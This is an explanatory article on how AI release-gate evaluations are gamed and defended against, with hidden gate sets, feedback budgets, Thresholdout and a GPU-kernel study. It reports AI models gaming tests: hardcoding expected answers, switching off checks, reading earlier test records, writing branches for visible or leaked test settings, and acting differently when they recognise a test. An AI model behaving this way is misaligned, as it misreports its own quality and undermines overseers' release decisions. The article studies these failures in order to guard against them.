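# How to stop teams gaming AI evaluations: hidden gate sets, private red-team suites and production replay

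## How a score can rise while quality does not

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output by a rule. Companies that build AI products run these tests on new versions, and many use the results to decide whether a version may replace the one their customers already have. This decision point is called a release gate. A version is released if it reaches the required results and otherwise goes back to its developers. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a strict form of gate, in which a fixed rule converts results on five dimensions into one of three verdicts: promote, hold or roll back.

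Other gates leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided at the time whether to release ChatGPT updates. The company ran automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Its experts spent hours talking to the model, safety evaluations could block a launch, and a small number of users tried the update before everyone else. People then weighed all of this evidence to decide whether to launch.

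The same people can build an AI system, write its tests, run them and approve its release. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a dedicated team at the company owns the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the test cases and run them. This makes the tests better, because the people closest to customers know best what a good answer looks like. It also means that developers know the tests very well, which is fine during development but a problem if the same tests are used to decide on the release.

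So it helps to keep separate sets of cases. A development set is one the team may read, run and tune against freely. A gate set contains the cases that count in the release decision, and a hidden gate set is one the developing team cannot see. A regression set contains known cases that the team reruns to check that nothing that used to work has broken. Anthropic expects scores on a regression set to be near 100%, and since the old version also passed it, a pass is no evidence of improvement.

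Having two sets also lets a team compare gains on visible and hidden cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated process improved an AI agent using 81 visible test cases, while another 19 stayed hidden from it. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, and the paper presents the similar increases as evidence of a real gain. The gain probably was real, although 10.5 points on 19 cases is a difference of only two cases.

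Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975 with British monetary policy in mind. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the auditing of universities, gave the law its familiar wording. For release gates, gaming means any change that raises an evaluation score without a matching gain in real quality, whether or not anyone intended it.

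### A support assistant with 500 test cases

An invented company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries, refunds and accounts. Its gate set has 500 cases, each with a customer's message and a standard for an acceptable reply. The assistant's true pass rate is 80%, meaning it would reply acceptably to four in five of all the requests customers might send. Nobody at the company knows this figure, and they can only estimate it from scores on test sets.

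The company will release a new version if it passes at least 415 of the 500 cases, or 83%. Before the release, the team tries 40 revisions. For simplicity, suppose that none of them improves the assistant, with one exception noted below. An accurate gate should then reject nearly all of them.

### Six routes past the gate

The first route is contamination, which is the presence of test cases, answers or close copies in a model's training data or in the material it is given during the test. Suppose that, in the normal course of their work, one person picks cases for the gate set from last year's closed support tickets and a colleague exports the same archive as training data. Of the 500 cases in the gate set, 75 are also in the training data. The assistant passes all 75 because it was trained on them, and it passes 340 of the other 425, or four in five. Its total is 415, exactly enough for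 release.

The overlap can be subtler than a copied ticket. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents small prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set and failed on a hidden one. In one task the same "entities" (think of customers) appeared in both the training data and the public test. Each value to predict had the form

y = β·x + b + noise

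where x stands for the measured features and b is a fixed quirk of the entity that the features do not reveal. An agent that averages an entity's past values captures b and looks brilliant, until it meets an entity it has never seen. By the verdict of two AI judges, averaged, agents took this shortcut in 82.5% of runs. The support company would have the same problem if different tickets from the same customers landed on both sides.

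*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without using the ability it is supposed to demonstrate. A support assistant, for example, ought to know the refund policy, even if the test writer worked from the same policy page.

Adaptive overfitting means fitting the accidents of one test set by repeatedly choosing changes according to its scores. It can happen even if none of the test content leaks. Suppose a team sees only the number of cases passed, out of 500, after each revision of its assistant. Revision 12 rewords the greeting, and the count rises from 401 to 406 because a few borderline cases happen to change result, so the team keeps the new greeting. Revision 13 passes three fewer cases, so the team discards it. After 40 such choices, the assistant suits these 500 cases a little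 better than it suits the customers, by an amount that depends on how many results the team has seen. Prasad and colleagues isolated this effect with a task whose labels are coin flips, so any lasting gain above 50% comes from fitting the particular flips.

More detailed feedback makes this happen much faster. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the failure reports printed the expected answers, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote those answers into its program. The core of the program was still a good algorithm, and it transferred best of all when the experimenters moved to a second study. A program can therefore be hard to classify as either honest or gamed.

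Training to the task means training narrowly on the kind of task the team knows the test contains, without using the test cases themselves. This is the exception mentioned above, because the assistant does improve. Suppose 300 of the 500 gate cases are refund requests, since those have clear right answers and are easy to write, but only one live message in ten concerns a refund. The team writes thousands of practice refund conversations, and the pass rate on refunds rises from 80% to 90%. The assistant now passes 30 more gate cases, which raises the gate score by six points to 86%, while the pass rate across all live messages rises by only one point.

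Training on the test task has had a large effect on public test scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a test of school mathematics (GSM8K). Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the task, the newer models' lead disappeared. They say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", and this seems right, because a company should train its product for the work it will do. But such training makes scores misleading when the test is meant to measure a broader ability than the task itself.

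A system can also become tuned to a test's layout, and unseen cases with the same layout will not reveal this. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic tuning of a harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a model. On 21 coding tasks not used in the tuning, one existing method gained 8.57 points over the starting harness. When the researchers changed only the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, the gain fell to 3.81. The figures are rough because there were only 21 tasks, but more than half of the gain seems to have depended on layout.

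The simplest way to raise a score without improving the model is to report the best of several runs. A model's answers vary, so testing the same version five times can produce five different scores. If every case has an independent four-in-five chance of success on each run, a single run reaches 415 about one time in twenty, and the best of five reaches it more than one time in five. A score can also be defined so that it counts only the best of several attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If each of three independent attempts has a four-in-five chance of success, the first is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the second is 0.8³, or 51.2%. Both figures describe the same assistant, but a customer with a lost parcel gets only one attempt, which has an 80% chance of success.

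Choosing among variants can also raise a score through luck. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers, let some companies test many variants privately and publish the one they preferred. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested while preparing Llama 4. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted to more than luck. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

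A fifth way a score can rise while quality does not is through a weakness in the grader, which is the program, AI model or person that scores each reply. Revision 23 tells the assistant to close by confirming what it has done. In 20 test cases the refund tool fails, the assistant confirms the refund anyway, and an AI grader that sees only the conversation passes all 20. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent that reports a booked flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Models with access to code can go further. NIST, the US standards institute, found in its own test logs that models had switched off checks and added logic that worked only for the test. It classifies both as "grader gaming".

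Finally, the model may recognise the test or find the answers. For example, an assistant searching the company's knowledge base, as it should, can find the test writer's spreadsheet of reference answers. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier test runs.

Recognition, or evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose every invented customer in the gate set has an order number starting with 000, and the assistant's training exercises used the same numbers and rewarded careful identity checks. The assistant now checks identity carefully for 000 orders and skips the step for real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task will do so in real use, so the test may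 still be representative. The score is misleading when the model reacts to features that only the test environment has, such as the 000 order numbers.

### Why good faith does not help much

In the invented company, the only person who might have cheated is the engineer who ran the test five times, and he may have believed that the first four runs were glitches. Branford and Kraft make a similar point about public benchmarks, that harm can come from practices that everyone considers normal and that each person could defend. NIST also sets blame aside for models. To judge whether a measurement is valid, it asks whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

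OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update shows that a release can go wrong without anyone cheating. The update added, among other changes, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. The company began to withdraw it within days.

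Telling people or models not to cheat is a weak remedy. Prasad and colleagues included a rule against exploiting leaks in half of their runs, and the rate of shortcut-taking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most agents that took a shortcut had noticed it, according to their records.

### Which defence covers which route

The alternatives address what a team or a model can see, and how often. A hidden gate set withholds the test cases from developers. A feedback budget sets in advance how many results developers may receive from a test set, and in how much detail. Access controls restrict which people and programs can reach the cases, answers and scoring code. Contamination checks look for signs that a model has already been exposed to the tests. Retirement removes a heavily used dataset from the gate. A private red-team suite is a collection of adversarial tests, hidden from the developing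 team, that try to provoke harmful or unsafe behaviour. Production replay reruns recorded real requests to a deployed system on the candidate version and grades the new responses before release.

Hiding the gate set helps less than people expect. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and argue that a private test set prevents one of them, the direct leak of test items into training data. Hiding the set also does not fix a bad grader, which scores hidden and visible cases the same way. Access controls stop a model from finding the answers only as long as it cannot break out of its test environment.

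In the table, "blocks" means the defence closes the route if the company carries it out well, and "weakens" means it shrinks the false gain or makes it easier to notice. The marks are based on how each defence works, and some could change with a different set-up. Every column has at least one "misses", and three rows have no "blocks".

| Route | Hidden gate set | Feedback budget | Access controls | Contamination checks | Retirement | Private red-team suite | Production replay |
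|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | weakens | misses | weakens | weakens | weakens | misses | weakens |
| Adaptive overfitting | weakens | blocks | weakens | misses | weakens | misses | weakens |
| Training to the task | misses | misses | misses | misses | weakens | weakens | blocks |
| Best of several runs or variants | weakens | blocks | weakens | misses | misses | misses | weakens |
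| Weakness in the grader | misses | misses | weakens | misses | misses | weakens | misses |
| Model finds the answers | misses | misses | blocks | misses | misses | misses | weakens |
| Model recognises the test | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | weakens |

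## Building a hidden gate set

The support company can build a hidden gate set in six steps. It should follow them in order, because each step settles something people would otherwise want to change after seeing results.

Building a hidden gate set starts with writing down the quality it should measure. "Good answers" is too vague to settle a dispute. A usable definition would be the share of all customer messages for which an experienced support agent would send the assistant's reply unchanged and the company's records are correct afterwards. Checking the records would have caught revision 23, which confirmed refunds that never happened. The College Board takes the same approach with the SAT, a test that many US universities use in admissions. According to its *Test Development*, it writes the specifications first, based on evidence about what college and careers require, and then the questions.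 People who write the cases first tend to measure whatever is easy to write, which is how the invented company ended up with 300 refund requests in a set of 500.

The next step is to choose the cases, which should reflect what customers send but should not come from the same pool as the development set. The company can draw the two sets from different customers and different weeks, since a repeated customer was enough to make the test misleading in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. If one live message in ten concerns a refund, about 50 of the 500 cases should too. Random sampling works badly for rare requests. If one message in 200 reports a stolen account, 500 random cases will contain two or three of them, which is too few to judge performance. The company can include 40 instead, give each one less weight in the total score, and set a separate minimum score for them. Somebody outside the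 developing team who has not read the development set should write cases for requests that are too new or too private to sample.

Two support agents then separately write down what an acceptable reply to each message must contain. If they cannot agree, the company drops the case. Mistakes matter more in a hidden set because the developers who would normally complain about a wrong answer never see it. Suppose 25 of the 500 standards are wrong, and good replies to those 25 messages fail. To reach 415, the assistant now has to pass 87% of the 475 sound cases, instead of the intended 83%. A trial run finds many of these errors. The College Board's *Research and Test Development* describes large-scale trials of SAT questions on representative groups of students. The support company can test its current assistant and a few human agents on the cases, and recheck any case that they all fail.

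The company has to write down the pass rule before anyone sees a candidate's score, because once a candidate has scored 412, somebody will have a good argument for lowering the pass mark from 415 to 410. The rule should cover the pass mark, the number of runs, what happens if a tool crashes halfway, and any separate minimums. With a pass mark of 415, an assistant whose true rate is still 80% passes about one time in twenty. One that has improved to 85% passes about nine times in ten, and one at exactly 83% passes about half the time. If the company dislikes these odds, it can add cases before scoring starts.

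Sealing the set means moving the cases, standards and pass rule out of every system that the developers or their tools can search. The company should also record a hash of the files, which is a short code computed from their contents that changes if anyone edits even one character. An auditor can then confirm that the cases behind a release decision are the ones the company sealed.

From then on, the team runs the gate set only on release candidates. It compares the 40 revisions on the development set and submits the best one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software in a similar way for years. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it on images it keeps private. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the software may not adapt to the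 test images or contact a server. A developer may submit once every four months, partly "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". NIST has since renamed the tests, but its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025) lists the same limit for the main tracks.

NIST also gives developers a few validation images, only to check that their software produces the same output on NIST's machines as on their own. Grother and colleagues warn that these images may not resemble the test images. A support company can give its teams a dozen throwaway cases for the same purpose. Without them, the first gate run will probably fail over something like a misnamed field, and somebody will ask for the error message, which will contain a hidden test case.

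### What to hide and what to publish

Parts of a hidden test can be public. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, the method of adding up the score and any thresholds. The design is the quality the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that quality.

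At the support company, the developers could know the definition of a good reply, how the company samples messages and checks answers, and whether past gate scores matched later customer complaints. They would not see the messages, the standards or the grader's instructions. The pass mark is probably the least important thing to hide, because a developer who knows it is 415 can do little with it without seeing cases or scores.

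NIST's face recognition tests come fairly close to this arrangement. Grother and colleagues name the types of photograph used, such as passport pictures and mugshots, and point developers to similar public collections, but they refuse to supply samples from the tests. They also promise to report error rates for particular groups of people and types of image. NIST's 2019 report on demographic differences gave results for nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images, showing policymakers how the algorithms performed on different groups without giving developers test images to tune on.

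The College Board publishes even more about the SAT's design. Its *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) contains the full test specifications, but every student who takes the digital test gets a unique form. The College Board also publishes its own studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Supporters of fully open benchmarks object that outsiders can't check a hidden test. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, publishes nearly all of its prompts, outputs and scoring code for this reason. Supporters of this approach would manage contamination by continually adding new tests. But outsiders can make a good deal of criticism without seeing the questions if the evidence for a test's validity is public. *What is the SAT?*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, criticises the SAT using the College Board's own figures. The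 College Board reports a correlation of 0.51 between scores and first-year grades. FairTest calls this number deceptive because scores account for only about 26% of the variation in grades, which is the square of the correlation.

An outsider still cannot find a wrong answer in a hidden set, so somebody independent of the developers has to read the cases. Secrecy can also lead a team to guess wrongly what the gate rewards. Truong and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding a decision rule made its decisions less accurate, particularly when the rule's owner did not know what people believed about it. A support team that wrongly thinks the gate rewards long replies will write long replies. This is a good reason to publish the gate's design, even inside a company.

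The case for the hybrid rests on economic theory and case studies. Truong and colleagues did not compare how much gaming occurs with and without a public design, and none of the benchmarks they examined fits the recommendation perfectly. Hiding the content is not enough to earn trust. Scale AI runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL, but it also sells training data to the companies it ranks.

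### Gallego's experiment with GPU programs

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested what a hidden condition catches when AI models do the optimising. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up small programs for a graphics chip (GPU) in 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. For each task, a model received a description and a working but slow program. After every attempt, it got detailed speed and correctness results for a few visible configurations, usually three. A configuration is a setting in which the program has to work, such as a particular input size or the prime number used in the arithmetic. A new program replaced the current best one if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the winner once on a hidden configuration.

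No prompt told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required programs that would work for any configuration. Of the 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a program at least 5% faster than the starting one on the visible configurations. On the hidden configuration, 16 of those 53 programs (30%) gave wrong answers or fell short of a 5% gain. The table groups all 53 by outcome, with one example of each. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

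| Outcome on the hidden configuration | Programs | Example: visible speed | Example: hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain carried over | 33 | 2.70 | 2.71 |
| Gain carried over, but the task text had revealed the configuration | 4 | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Correct answers, but tuning only for visible configurations | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 10.6 | failed |
| Strategy fitted to the visible data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
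| Chip already at its limit | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The program that went from 8.14 to 0.90 is the easiest to follow. It came from Opus 4.7, and its structure, with the calculations left out, was this:

```
if (d == 2u) {
    // short calculation, tuned by hand
} else {
    // general loop, never tuned
}
```

The program reads d, a property of the problem, when it starts. d was 2 in every visible configuration and 3 in the hidden one, so the visible tests always ran the fast part and the hidden test always ran the slow part. The model's explanation referred to d = 2 as "the benchmark case". The instructions prohibited hardcoding such values. This program met that rule because it read d from the input before checking whether it was 2.

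Code can be tuned to the visible setting in this way without explicitly checking for it. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine and doubled the program's speed in the visible setting, which used the routine three times in each thread. The hidden setting used it 15 times, which overloaded the chip's fastest memory and cut the program to about a third of its original speed, even though no line of the code mentioned either setting.

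The wrong answers came from parts of programs that no visible test had run. Opus 4.7 wrote versions of one program for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the visible sizes, and sent every other size, including the hidden size of 24, to the version for 32. The three programs with a badly fitted strategy had no such branch. In one of them, Gemini had to sort points into buckets, and its method worked well when the points were spread evenly, as they were in the visible data. In the hidden data, a single bucket received about 38% of the points, and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

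In the fourth kind of failure, the models wrote a special branch for the hidden configuration, which three of the task descriptions had named by mistake. Four winning programs had such a branch, and Gallego counts them as passes in the headline figure. That figure also counts two programs as failures although nothing was wrong with them, because the chip left no room for further speedup. Removing those two leaves 14 failures, and adding the four leaked cases brings the total of suspect programs to 18, or 34%.

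Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the hint in the description and once without, to check that the leaked text had caused those branches. Four of the nine winning programs contained a branch written for the hidden configuration when the hint was included, and those branches disappeared when it was removed. GPT-5.5 did add one new branch without the hint, for a value used in a well-known cryptographic standard, but it had tuned its code equally for the other values and its gain was real.

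The effect on scores is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed with the hint, and eight of nine passed without it. On one task, GPT-5.5's hidden speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the hint, while Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17 and Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29. With one run in each condition, chance could account for much of this. The experiment is good evidence that models use hints they happen to receive, but weak evidence about how much those hints raise scores.

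Gallego draws six design rules from the results. The most useful one for other fields is that nobody should be able to list or guess the hidden condition. A prime number from a short list of published standards breaks this rule, because a model can write a branch for every number on the list. An input size of 1,536 works better than 1,024 or 2,048, because models guess powers of two. The gate should also measure both correctness and performance. Eight of the nine programs with one-sided tuning gave correct answers on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the program they had replaced, so a gate that checked only the answers would have passed all eight.

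The remaining rules are easier to follow. Someone should search the task text for leaks and the winning code for branches that depend on the test settings, though the code search will miss cases like the multiplication routine. Written prohibitions help little, since a model can obey the wording and still do what the author wanted to prevent. A report should give the reason for each failure along with the total.

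Under these rules, the support company should choose a hidden set that the team can't easily predict. If it sells in four countries and holds back the German messages, the team can guess that and tune for German. Messages that customers send after the team has submitted its candidate are much harder to prepare for. The grader should check whether the reply solved the customer's problem, since a reply can be free of errors and still be worse than the old one.

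Gallego presents the study as evidence that these failures exist and of how they work, but it is too small to give a reliable failure rate. All the programs ran on Apple's M1 Pro chip, with one run for each task and model. Even if the 53 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. An AI model assigned the causes of failure, and a second AI grader that didn't see the first one's grades agreed on 15 of 21 programs. Gallego also repeated three of the Opus runs. One produced almost exactly the same hidden slowdown through a different trick, one remained sound, and the third never beat the starting program. The models received far more feedback than a release gate should give, and Gallego proves a bound on how much a given amount of feedback can inflate a score. The study does not test chat assistants, although an assistant's prompt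 can contain a special rule for test cases just as easily as a program can.

### Training to the task

Even without a leak, the support team can know that the gate contains refund requests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) separates contamination from "biased overtraining", its name for training to the task. A developer can carefully avoid contamination and still train to the task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which trained agents to work at a computer's command line, compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark cases, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This is a sensible way to find copied cases, but it cannot show how much of a score comes from practice at command-line work, which some of those benchmarks test.

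Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose comparison of 56 models appeared earlier, measured the effect of such practice with a regression:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy on the benchmark and C is the computing power used to train it. The constant c marks the point where models begin to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that point. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal computing power. Giving every model equal practice made θ small and statistically insignificant.

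Two further experiments support practice over memorised questions as the explanation for the newer models' lead. In the first, the researchers gave some of the older models the extra practice and changed nothing else. Those models gained a similar lead, which disappeared once all the models had practised. In the second, the researchers rewrote the questions from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in the multiple-choice style of the general-knowledge test. Newer models had shown no advantage on the original versions but led on the rewritten ones. Having memorised the general-knowledge questions would not have helped them there, but being good at that style of question would. A freshly written, perfectly hidden set of multiple-choice questions would presumably have shown the same misleading lead.

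Their remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that this makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks, and they recommend it as the default. It takes extra computing power, and for many tasks suitable practice material is scarce or belongs to somebody else.

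The method suits a company choosing a model to build on. It suits a release gate less well, because customers will use the assistant as it is, with whatever practice it has had. A simpler remedy for a gate is to test the mix of requests that customers send. If the set has 50 refund cases instead of 300, the team's practice on refunds adds five passes, or one point, which matches the improvement across live messages.

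### Wider coverage and unpredictable choice

No test can include every kind of request, so a narrow training effort can always neglect some of them. One old answer is to make the test's subjects unpredictable. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for a civil service examination would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose.

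Ederer and colleagues study the idea in a model with an employer, a worker and two tasks. The employer wants reasonable effort on both. The worker finds one easier, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for results on each task, the worker concentrates too heavily on the easier one. Instead, the employer can announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the work is done.

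Suppose the support team has time to raise its pass rate by ten points on refunds, ten on deliveries, or five on each. The gate will give one subject a weight of 80% and the other 20%, and nobody will know which until the end. Working only on refunds raises the team's score by either eight points or two, while splitting the effort raises it by five for certain. The average is five either way, so secrecy changes the team's behaviour only if the team dislikes risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme does better than the hidden one if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, if the worker has no private knowledge, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. Even where the hidden scheme does better, the worker bears more risk and the employer has to pay for that. The hidden scheme does best when the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks, or when the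 worker is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate.

Unlike this model, a release gate has a pass mark. If the team needs a rise of six points, the balanced plan is certain to fail, while the gamble on refunds succeeds half the time. Hidden weights would then encourage the behaviour the company wanted to stop. A minimum score for each kind of request deals with this, even if everybody knows the minimums.

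Minimums cannot help with kinds of request the testers have never thought of. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models this problem as a game between a tester and a developer who each know only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the tester publishes a fixed selection, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no such selection can guarantee the best result for society while the tester's knowledge is incomplete. If the tester instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer's best plan is to train for everything that might be on the list. A developer who overestimates how much the tester knows will even work on tasks the tester has never heard of.

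How well this works depends on what the developer expects to be tested on. Let B be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss to society is then at most 4B times the distance between the developer's expectations and what people really need. Suppose 10% of live messages concern refunds, but the developer expects refunds to make up 15% of the gate and expects the other topics in the right proportions to each other. The distance is 0.05, so the loss is at most a fifth of B. If the distance is 0.25 or more, the formula gives no useful limit, because the loss can never exceed B anyway.

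Every test also tells the developer something about the gate set. If a tester reveals k tasks in each round, the developer has seen m = kt after t rounds, and Truong and colleagues give 4B·m/(m + F) as the limit on the loss, where F is the number of tasks that exist. If a support company has 40 kinds of request and reveals five at each release, the limit is 0.8B after two releases and above B after three. Revealing fewer tasks makes the limit rise more slowly, but a score based on fewer tasks is noisier. A company that tells its developers only whether they passed can avoid part of this trade-off, because it can score many kinds of request without naming them.

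The lasting remedy is for the tester to keep finding and filling gaps in the test. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from a public test, grouped by eight underlying skills. The tester knew only four of the skills at first. When the tester never widened the test, the loss kept growing as the developer learned what to expect. When the tester kept filling gaps, the loss rose for a while and then fell. The simulation relies on the model's assumptions, so it does not show how real developers would respond. Filling gaps is also slow in practice. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

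Secrecy would matter much less if a gate covered everything customers ask for in the right proportions, because a team that trained for the gate would be training for its customers. A support company's gate can get closer to this than a public benchmark can, because the company knows what its customers write. When they complain about a kind of request the gate lacks, the company can add such cases to the next version.

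## How much a team learns from each test result

A gate set can become less reliable even if nobody on the team ever sees a case. Suppose the support team sees how many gate cases each of its 40 revisions passes and releases the one that passes the most, although all 40 have a true pass rate of 80%.

The counts will still differ, because 500 cases are only a sample of what customers send. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the true rate:

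√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 points, or about nine cases. If the scores are independent, the best of 10 revisions looks on average about 2.8 points better than it is (1.54 standard errors), and the best of 40 looks about 3.9 points better (2.16 standard errors). The chance that at least one of the 40 reaches the pass mark of 415 is nearly nine in ten, compared with one in twenty for a single revision. The inflation grows more slowly as the number of revisions rises, so even the best of 1,000 would look only 5.8 points too good.

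Real revisions resemble each other, which makes the inflation smaller. Two independent revisions would get different results on about 160 of the 500 cases, while a reworded greeting might change only 20. The two versions then pass or fail together on the other 480 cases, and luck on those cases cannot make one look better than the other. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of changed results. If any two of the 40 revisions differ on 20 cases, it comes to

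3.9 × √(20 / 160) ≈ 1.4 points

and the chance that at least one revision reaches 415 falls to about one in five. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, mention a 2019 paper in which Mania and colleagues used this similarity to explain why popular benchmarks had worn so well. The models that researchers submit tend to make the same predictions.

### A limit that holds for any strategy

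So far the team has only picked a winner. A team can also use each result to decide what to try next, and this can raise the score further. Gallego proves a limit on the inflation that holds whatever the team does. Let N be the number of cases and B the difference between the best and worst possible score on one case, which is 1 for pass or fail. Let k be the total feedback in bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and a count between 0 and 500 is about nine. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no revision scores more than r above its true rate, where

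r = B·√(((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The proof counts the revisions the team could write. If each revision depends only on the answers so far, k bits of answers can lead to at most 2^(k+1) different revisions, and in principle someone could list them all before choosing the test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that a given revision on the list scores r or more above its true rate is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this by 2^(k+1) gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one revision on the list does so. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

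For 40 yes-or-no answers, 500 cases and β = 0.05, r is about 18 points. This is much larger than 3.9 for three reasons. First, 3.9 is an average, and one time in twenty the best of 40 independent revisions will look more than 5.4 points too good. Second, Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true pass rate, so it allows for the wider scatter of scores near 50%. This raises the limit to 8.2 points for 40 revisions that the team wrote before seeing any results. Third, the rest of the increase comes from not knowing which revisions the team will write, so the limit has to cover about two trillion possible revisions, although the team writes only 40.

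More detailed feedback quickly makes the limit useless:

| Feedback from the 500 cases | Bits | Limit on inflation (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer in total | 1 | 6.6 points |
| A yes-or-no answer for each of 40 revisions | 40 | 18 points |
| The number of passes for each of 40 revisions | 359 | 50 points |
| The result on every case for each of 40 revisions | 20,000 | none (above 100 points) |

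To bring the limit for 40 yes-or-no answers down to three points, the company would need about 17,500 cases.

Gallego also shows that a team can use yes-or-no answers to produce inflation that grows at the worst-case rate, with the square root of k/N. Suppose the grader gives each reply a mark between 0 and 1, and the assistant's replies all earn 0.8. The team sorts customers into 80 equal groups by order number and pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a version whose replies earn 1.0 for one group and 0.6 for the other, and asks whether this version beats the ordinary one. A yes means that the gate set happens to contain more customers from the favoured group. After 40 questions, the team builds a version that favours whichever group in each pair is more common in the gate set. This version still averages exactly 0.8 across all customers, but about 0.845 on the gate set.

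No sensible team would build this assistant on purpose, but an automated search might find something similar, since the models in Gallego's experiment wrote special branches for the test settings without being asked.

### Thresholdout

Researchers have designed algorithms that let people reuse a hidden set many times while revealing very little about it. Thresholdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, compares the hidden set with data that the team can already see. At the support company it would work like this:

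1. The company chooses a tolerance, such as four points, and a budget, such as five.
2. For each revision, a program computes the pass rates on the development set and the gate set.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the tolerance, give or take some random noise, the program returns the development score.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the gate score with random noise added and takes one off the budget.
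5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose a revision scores 84% on the development set and 82% on the gate set. The program returns 84%, and the team learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If another revision scores 90% and 81%, the program might return 81.4%, which is the gate score plus some noise, and the budget falls to four. The team uses up its budget mainly when it has overfitted the development set. The noise hides the effect of any single case on the answers. This technique comes from differential privacy, which lets people publish statistics without exposing anyone's personal data.

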